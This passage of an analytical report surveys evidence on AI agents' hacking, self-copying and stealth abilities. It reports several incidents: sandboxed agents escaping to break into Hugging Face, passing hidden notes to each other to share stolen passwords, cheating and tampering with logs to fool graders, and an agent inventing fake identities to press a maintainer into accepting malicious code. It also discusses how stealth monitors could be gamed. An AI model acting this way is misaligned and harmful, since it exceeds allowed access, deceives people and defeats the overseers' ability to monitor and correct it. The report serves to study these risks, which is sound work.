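| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | No completions |

The agents started with access to the network, so these tests left out the first break-in. The networks had no defenders or security software, and agents were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but couldn't say how the model would do against well-defended ones.

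AISI also sets shorter tasks that test single skills, such as finding and exploiting one flaw. Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of the expert-level ones, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete 80 percent of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend by so much that AISI's longest task, at 12 hours, was too short to measure them properly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded in February that agents lose track of longer tasks, but these results make that conclusion outdated, at least for hacking.

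Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 matches or beats Mythos 5 across its internal hacking tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 improved only modestly on Mythos Preview, and that sceptics consider GPT-5.5 about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. If the sceptics are right, Anthropic has less of a lead than it suggests, and hacking skill is less likely to depend on one company's special training.

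In July AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warns that open models may not repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. But *Sovereign by necessity?* concludes that autonomous intrusion into a weakly defended company network is no longer limited to a few closed models. If the gap stays this small, a spy who doesn't want a developer watching can wait half a year for an open-weight model instead of paying to train a private one.

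### Networks with alarms

In 2025, researchers at New York University built an early prototype, described in *Ransomware 3.0*, in which a language model ran an extortion attack from reconnaissance to the ransom note. Modest open-weight models were good enough for this. But the researchers left out lateral movement, persistence and advanced evasion, so the prototype showed that a model could link the stages of a simple attack but gave little evidence about whether it could last inside a defended network.

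*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, June 2026) built eight simulated company networks with 156 machines, most of them useless to an attacker. Some networks had antivirus software or honeypots, which are fake targets that reveal intruders. Some machines restarted periodically, so an agent had to find a way to keep its access. In selected networks, a simulated defender reacted to suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins.

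The agents had two hours and up to 500 steps. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's programming agent Codex, completed 31.7 percent of the tasks on average. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 15 percent, not counting 12 runs in which it refused to continue, and Kimi 2.6 completed about 6 percent. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 about specific weaknesses, its score rose to 46.3 percent. These scores are lower than those on AISI's networks, but the networks, time limits and scoring all differed, so the gap doesn't measure how much the defences helped.

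When antivirus software deleted one of the agents' tools, they could alter the tool and quickly get back in, much as GTG-20006's agents rebuilt its malware. But they also made mistakes that a patient human spy would make less often. They repeatedly walked into honeypots, triggered warnings in the logs, and wasted time on machines with no weaknesses. After breaking into one company's internal wiki, they failed to search it properly for the passwords they needed next.

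The noise may partly reflect how researchers score such tests. Liu and colleagues counted the machines an agent took over, so an alarm mattered only if it led to a defence that stopped the agent. *StealthBench* (2026) measures stealth directly by having language models judge records of what hacking agents did. Across the model families it covers, agents could solve some tasks only by being reckless. With a detailed scoring guide, the judges were consistent enough to classify stealth reliably.

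The second result could matter more than the first because a reliable automatic judge would make stealth easy to grade, and any developer or spy agency could then reward stealthy agents. However, *StealthBench* leaves open whether real security products would catch the same mistakes as the judges, and whether an agent could learn to look stealthy to a judge while still leaving traces. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026), another test of attack agents, leaves how easily defenders could detect them to future work.

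### Copying a model and paying to run it

*RepliBench* (2025), AISI's first broad test of self-copying, divides the job into obtaining a model's weights, installing them on new computers, finding money or computing power, and keeping access to that computing power. AISI tested seven models on 20 kinds of task, mostly with simulated versions of outside services. Given ten tries at each task, the best model scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 kinds and on the hardest versions of nine.

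The models were good at renting computers through a provider's website and at sending cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. But every model failed the identity check, which required a fake identity document and a matching photograph, and the models struggled to set up copies that would keep running. An AI has to complete every part of the job to replicate on its own, so these models couldn't do it despite scoring high on most tasks.

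In May 2026, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, tested a larger part of the process from start to finish. Its agents had to break into a vulnerable machine, collect passwords, and start a working copy of a model there, along with its scaffold and instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33 percent. Opus 4, Anthropic's model from May 2025, succeeded in about 5 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model running on a single data-centre graphics processor, succeeded in 33 percent.

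Opus 4.6 installed a copy of Qwen rather than itself, because a rented model has no access to its own weights. Its 81 percent success rate therefore shows that it can spread an open-weight model. To escape from Anthropic, it would first have to steal its own weights. The copies would also be weaker attackers than Opus, because they would have only Qwen's skill. At a success rate of 33 percent, each copy would have to attack at least four suitable machines for the number of copies to grow, since four attempts yield 1.3 new copies on average and three yield just under one.

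Machines that an agent could copy itself to may be scarce outside the lab. Palisade made its targets vulnerable on purpose, and a real target would also need enough computing power to run the model. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using agents to automate known hacking methods than about self-copying. Still, the evidence on self-copying is much better than it was when Uuk and colleagues called it "speculative".

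These results show what models can do when told to. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), the paper on Palisade's experiment, reports that AISI's measure of self-copying ability rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025, but that AISI saw no model try to copy itself spontaneously.

Evidence on whether agents can earn and use money is patchier. The agents in *CyberChainBench* didn't have to move or spend their simulated profits. According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a self-supporting agent would need to earn money and reliably turn it into computing power. People were already trying agents out on trading and freelance work, but in April 2026 the agents still typically depended on a human operator for computing power. An agent could in principle pay people to help with identity checks, as GTG-50020 did, but it would have to find and trust human accomplices.

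### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone asking them to. OpenAI had been testing how well an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could exploit software flaws, and had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet, but escaped through previously unknown flaws in a service that supplied them with software packages. They targeted Hugging Face because they guessed it might have the answers to their test.

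Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems and copied four private code repositories. They went from running code in one place to administrator-level control across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Agents in separate sandboxes had found that they could leave each other notes in the package service, and they used the notes to share stolen passwords and working methods.

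Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had broken in. Its AI-assisted monitoring had caught the intrusion, and its logs held more than 17,000 of the agents' actions, or about four a minute if spread evenly over three days. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after an alert about its own systems. The intrusion was fast and skilled, but it lasted only days, and a spy would want one to last far longer.

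The agents lasted longer inside OpenAI. They had begun leaving notes in May, and an internal team noticed one doing so later that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call let the test continue. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July and revoked the agents' passwords. By 8 July agents had found a new way to pass notes. On 19 July agents running on a different unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access.

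This was persistence in the security sense, since the agents regained access after OpenAI had discovered part of the intrusion. But they persisted in large part because people saw warnings and missed their significance. A discovery rate, d, depends on the defender as well as the intruder. Even a noisy agent can last a long time in a network where nobody follows up the alarms.

OpenAI's account only partly supports press reports that the agents covered their tracks. OpenAI found that the models sometimes tried to erase or alter records so that an automated grader wouldn't notice they had cheated. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that graders and monitors relied on, and it found little evidence that the models were trying to fool human reviewers.

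Outsiders have checked some of this. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In a summary, Greenblatt says that about 1,200 agents took part in the unapproved coordination. The agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it, including by tampering with logs.

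### How office tasks led to hacking

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, so OpenAI's training records are better evidence that agents can also hack during other work. In May, an agent with a spreadsheet task couldn't open the files it needed because it had no internet access, so it tried to break into the package service to get online. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent took administrator control of its own environment, changed the time and earned its reward.

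OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during part of the research model's training. The company had trained the model to persist at hard tasks and collaborate with other agents. Ordinary businesses want both abilities, but they also helped make this model effective at intrusion.

Impossible tasks seem to have made the problem worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, or 22 percent, but these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. A simple model of training shows why. Let s be the chance that an honest attempt succeeds, and u the chance that a cheat works and gets past the grader. If both earn the same reward and failure earns nothing, training favours cheating whenever

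u > s

On an impossible task s is zero, so training favours any cheat that ever works. It also favours whatever makes u larger, including hiding the cheat from the grader. Developers can therefore end up rewarding a kind of stealth that no customer asked for. They have good reasons to stop this, because cheating makes a model less useful and its test scores less meaningful, and OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the cheats it has seen. But AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so the problem isn't limited to OpenAI.

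### Fake identities in a British test

A few weeks later AISI had an incident of its own, which provides better evidence of deception. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs agents took unapproved actions against real people and organisations. Nine of the ten runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, about a fifth of that model's 43 runs, and the other used GPT-5.6 Sol.

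In the worst case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The agent was trying to solve the task it had been given, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

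The attempt failed because the maintainer refused the code. AISI discovered the activity when its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around some restrictions.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, mistakes led the agent to think it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, though other agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI isn't sure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The incident is good evidence that a general-purpose model can come up with a deceptive plan by itself, but it is of little use for estimating how often one would do so in ordinary use. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out broadly similar unapproved attacks in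 simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

### Whether ordinary training is enough

These results suggest that developers would have produced many of the abilities relevant to a takeover even without covert buyers. Anthropic says the hacking skill of Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model than Mythos 5, "likely emerges from its general capabilities, rather than targeted training". METR finds that the length of ordinary software tasks that models can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, and AISI's doubling time for hacking is 4.7 months. These similar rates would be a coincidence if hacking skill depended on special training.

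This evidence is not conclusive, because Anthropic made that statement about Sonnet 5, and the strongest hacking models may have had more specialised training. Many legitimate buyers also want models that can find software flaws, so some "ordinary" training is probably training in hacking. Hacking skills may therefore not appear automatically in every model that is good at office work, but the legitimate demand still weakens the claim that these skills need covert buyers.

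If the inference is right, covert demand matters less for creating these abilities than for assembling and using them. Developers can do a lot to restrain a model that has these abilities. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack systems outside the test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that its customers get. An intelligence service could do the opposite without teaching the model to hack, by writing instructions that encourage intrusion and building a scaffold that keeps the model going.

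The inference is weakest for long-term stealth, because none of these tests comes close to measuring it. To be 95 percent confident that an agent's daily chance of discovery is below 1 percent, a researcher would need to see about 300 days of activity without discovery. With two-hour runs like those of Liu and colleagues, that would take about 3,600 consecutive undetected runs against realistic defenders. Even then, the result would apply to a long stay only if the risk were the same in the first two hours as in the third month. It probably isn't, since breaking in produces more detectable activity than waiting, while a long stay gives defenders time to install new tools and search old logs.

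AISI plans to equip its simulated networks with active monitoring and defenders who respond to attacks. That would show whether AI agents can avoid setting off an alarm for a few hours, which is about as long as a thief needs to stay hidden. A spy agency that wanted to know whether an AI agent could stay hidden for a year would still have to test that itself, most likely on a real target.
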